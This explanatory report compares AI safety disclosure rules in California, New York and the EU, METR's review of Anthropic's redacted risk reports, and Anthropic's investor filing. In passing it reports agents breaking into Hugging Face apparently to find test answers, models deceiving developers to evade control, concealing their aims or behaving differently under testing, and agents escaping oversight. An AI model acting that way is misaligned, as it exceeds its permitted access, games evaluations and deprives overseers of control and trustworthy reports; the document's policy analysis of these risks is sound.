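Verification would be difficult, though more so for some activities than for others. Inspectors cannot detect a new idea in a researcher's notebook, so McGinnis is right that a general ban on dangerous research would be hard to verify. The largest training runs are easier to monitor because they need huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. An agreement that covered only those runs would miss smaller models and more efficient training methods.

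Bengio argues that if all countries could coordinate perfectly, they could avoid dangerous experiments even without knowing how to control advanced AI. Perfect coordination is unlikely, but a national law can at least bind every company in the country. A company that fears losing to a more reckless rival therefore has a good reason to support rules that apply to both.

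## What must AI developers reveal about worst-case risks?

No law requires AI developers to publish a worst case that outsiders can compare with a rival's, or to estimate how many people that worst case could harm. The largest developers must publish their safety policies and summaries of their risk assessments. Officials receive some further information in confidence, and companies can keep the rest private. Even when a company invites outsiders to examine its evidence, as Anthropic did in 2026, the public may see very little of it.

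### Duties in California, New York and the European Union

In September 2025 California became the first American state to pass a safety law for frontier AI, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, has the full text (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

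SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The law counts only harm that comes about in one of these ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
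- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could be this dangerous and what they do about it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information they removed and why.

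Companies also use powerful models internally, sometimes long before the public hears of them. A developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from this internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The state's public records law does not apply to these summaries or to reports of serious incidents. From 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report on incidents that combines the figures and leaves out the companies' names.

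New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that developers must report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, and that the public cannot obtain those reports under the state's records law either. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes a similar law that Illinois has passed, which takes effect in 2027.

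The European Union's AI Act uses a broader concept, systemic risk, which covers large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They send the European Commission's AI Office a full report on each model, but they have to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The summary may leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

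| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| The public sees | Safety framework and a summary of the risks of each new model | Safety framework and a report on each model | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary |
| Only officials see | Incident reports and summaries of the risks of internal use | Incident reports | Full frameworks, model reports and incident reports |
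| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Congress has not overridden the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's attorney general announced on 17 November 2026 a unit to enforce the act. California's Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow federal rules on reporting incidents instead of the state's if it finds the federal rules at least as strict.

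### Why outsiders cannot compare the companies

Chemical plant managers must report how far away a gas cloud could do harm and how many people live within that distance, using assumptions that the EPA chose. AI developers choose their own danger thresholds and tests, then summarise the results in their own words. If one company reports that its model is below its threshold for biological weapons and another reports that its model is above its own, the second model may be more dangerous, or the second company may have set a lower threshold.

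A model that could help someone kill 60 people and one that could help someone kill 60 million both exceed California's threshold for catastrophic risk, and the law does not require developers to distinguish between them. A threshold is a sensible way to decide which dangers a company must assess, but it does not replace an estimate of how much harm the worst case could cause.

California's confidential summaries of internal risk are the closest thing to a chemical plant's offsite consequence analysis. But Americans can read the chemical analyses in a federal reading room, while nobody outside government has a right to see the AI summaries. A California Assembly committee described SB 53 as "very light-touch", and it is much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

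The rules on reporting accidents also differ. Chemical plants report many fairly small accidents. AI developers in California must report an incident if a catastrophic risk has caused harm, or if someone has died or been injured because a developer lost control of a model or failed to protect its weights (the learned numbers that make it work). They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

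The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 might well fall outside all these categories. It injured nobody and caused far less harm than the law's definition requires, and OpenAI could plausibly argue that its agents were looking for test answers, not trying to deceive the company. California would then depend on OpenAI to report the incident voluntarily, even though near misses like this are probably the best available evidence about worse accidents.

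Regulators have no formula for an AI version of EPA's distance tables, but they could set common assumptions for a narrower comparison. For example, they could require every developer to switch off its model's refusals and report how much the model helps a novice with a standard set of dangerous tasks. This would follow EPA's practice of ignoring safeguards that might fail, and it would let outsiders rank the models. The ranking would not show how many people were exposed, and it could be misleading if a model behaved differently during testing than in use.

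### One risk report in two versions

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the dangers of its models. One section covers the possibility that AI will greatly speed up AI research. Faster research would leave companies and governments less time to notice a dangerous ability and prepare for it, though it is not a disaster in itself.

In an outside review of the report for February 2026, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that a survey of Anthropic's staff gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its framing and the lack of detail in its questions. Readers of the public version could not have fully checked these findings. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from that version and a private supplement with some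 results of the company's monitoring for signs of faster research.

The next report, in August, again had a public and a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the technology commentator Markus Brinsa (2026), describes how they differed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

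The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader could reasonably have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. An estimate of 1.97 is less than 2 per cent below two, a gap far smaller than the measurement uncertainty. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's own safety policy has a threshold at that point. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its review, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) more cautiously called it plausible that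 the threshold had been crossed by July, while accepting that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models at that time was low.

METR published that review on 5 November. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, that it had met the threshold. It said it had based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

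### What METR saw and could not show

Alongside its review, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff had worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speedup.

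Both figures are very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one. At 1.3 times, progress that used to take two years would take about 18 months, and at 3 times it would take eight months. Governments deciding how quickly to write new rules would want to know which rate is closer to the truth.

The public cannot narrow the range because Anthropic, according to METR, redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's training methods are improving, and details of its forecasts and of what is holding its research back. The published benchmark scores help only a little. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's estimates from them ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on the method of analysis.

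Redactions on this scale are not inevitable. In its spring 2026 study of four companies, including Anthropic, METR reported that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. METR was investigating whether agents could escape control, which perhaps requires fewer commercial secrets to answer than how fast a company is improving its models.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. It did so before METR reached any conclusion. The result would have helped outsiders judge whether safety work was keeping up.

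On 27 November the chair of the House of Commons committee on business and science asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. Pip White, who runs the company's British and Irish business, replied a week later in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), refusing to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepts that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls the decision a trade-off that the company is still assessing.

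### What Anthropic told investors

American law requires a company selling shares to the public to describe the main risks of the investment. Anthropic published its description in October 2026. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI. Anthropic also told investors that its models write much of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research or introduce weaknesses into later models. It added that its ability to measure how well aligned its models are may decline, because models have become better at concealing their aims.

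Anthropic also warned in the filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurance has mattered in earlier disputes about dangerous technologies. AI companies have no liability cap like the one Congress gave the nuclear industry, but people harmed in a catastrophe could still go uncompensated if the damage bankrupted the company.

In some ways investors received a franker account than the safety laws require. A company can be sued for misleading investors about a serious risk, so its lawyers have a strong reason to mention everything. The drawback is length. The risk section takes up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to Barbara Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). A chart in Madison Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026) puts it at 69,800 words,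 compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take more than four and a half hours.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely and thought it played down the danger. He complained that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats misalignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, so that Anthropic sounds as much as possible like a normal company. His reading is compatible with Nolan's account, because a startling phrase can have little effect in a document this long.

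The warnings that Nolan quotes also give no probabilities and describe no particular accident. They resemble a chemical plant's worst-case scenario that omits how far the harm would reach and how many people it could affect. They also address harm to the business, which is what securities law is for. An investor who dislikes the risk can invest elsewhere, but the public cannot opt out of a danger to humanity.

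### Attackers, rivals and the case for secrecy

The Department of Justice wanted to restrict disclosure of chemical worst-case scenarios because they could help an attacker choose a target. The same concern applies to parts of an AI risk report. A full account of how a model helped testers plan a biological attack could help someone else plan one, and a list of the weaknesses in a company's monitoring could help an AI agent or a thief get past it.

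Anthropic gave METR a different reason for its redactions: to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, made the same argument publicly and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The public has an interest in keeping such methods secret, because the whole industry might reach dangerous abilities sooner if rivals learned how to go faster.

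But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's profits. White's letter describes the information as "highly commercially sensitive" as well as useful to competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason contributed to a given redaction. The argument for secrecy is also much stronger for training methods than for results. A rival would gain little from learning that the central estimate was just below two.

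Fear of helping rivals is also a weak reason to keep legislators from reading the evidence under supervision. A company could let a few members of a parliamentary committee read it and take notes but not copies, as visitors do in the reading rooms for chemical plants. White's letter does not mention this option. A member could still leak what they had read, but Anthropic accepted the same risk with METR's staff.

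### Auditors, officials and whistleblowers

Auditors can check a company without publishing its secrets. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues propose that independent experts examine confidential records, interview staff and verify developers' safety claims. The full report would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors on similar terms.

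Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, so their approval means that the evidence the company supplied looks sound. At the second, auditors see more private information and examine the whole company. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

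Auditors may also hesitate to criticise a company that can deny them future access. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work, but acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One member of its team discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and later declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague check that person's work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want a non-profit body, working to government-approved standards, to oversee the auditors. Some of these authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, so they could benefit if their proposals were adopted.

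California requires AI developers to explain how they use outside assessors, but not to hire an auditor. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will therefore depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the state attorney general's suspicions.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. They can report a substantial danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company without facing retaliation. An engineer on another team who found the same evidence would have to rely on older, more general laws. SB 53 does not protect employees who warn the public, as the workers' union at Bhopal did when it put up posters about the danger. The state may share whistleblowers' reports with other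 officials, but the public records law does not cover the reports.

States could also exchange confidential AI safety reports through a secure system that financial regulators already use, as Keshav Narayan suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026). That could help a state with few AI specialists, or let officials notice that two companies had reported similar failures. But the public would be no better informed, and more people could leak the reports.

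The federal government has been more secretive than the states. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). With chemical plants, the government restricts the results but publishes the full method, so anyone can judge whether the assumptions are reasonable. With AI models, people cannot judge whether the tests are strict or find out what happens when a model does badly. Officials have good reason to hide the exact test questions, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but this does not explain withholding the general rules.

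### What can people do with the information?

People near a chemical plant can move away, learn when to stay indoors or press the company to store less gas. These options have no close equivalent for a danger from AI that could arise anywhere. Most people can act on information about AI only as voters, customers, employees or investors. In those roles they need to compare companies or proposed rules, but current disclosures are poor at helping them do so.

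Many Americans are already concerned about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports an October poll in which 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) includes a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These answers don't show how likely people think a disaster is or what they would give up to avoid it. Someone who gave extinction a 1 per cent chance and someone who thought it probable could both say they were very concerned.

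In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and false information, which worried them more than catastrophe throughout. This is evidence against the common objection that publicising extreme risks distracts from immediate ones. But the participants read headlines in an online survey, and the experiment did not test whether they could tell a likely danger from an unlikely one, which people found difficult in the experiments on arsenic and electric shocks.

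Organisations that an AI agent might attack can do more with the facts than most individuals can. A hospital or software company that learns how agents broke into another firm can check for the same weakness, but it needs the details within days. California's first annual incident report is not due until 2027, and its combined figures will not show which weaknesses to fix.
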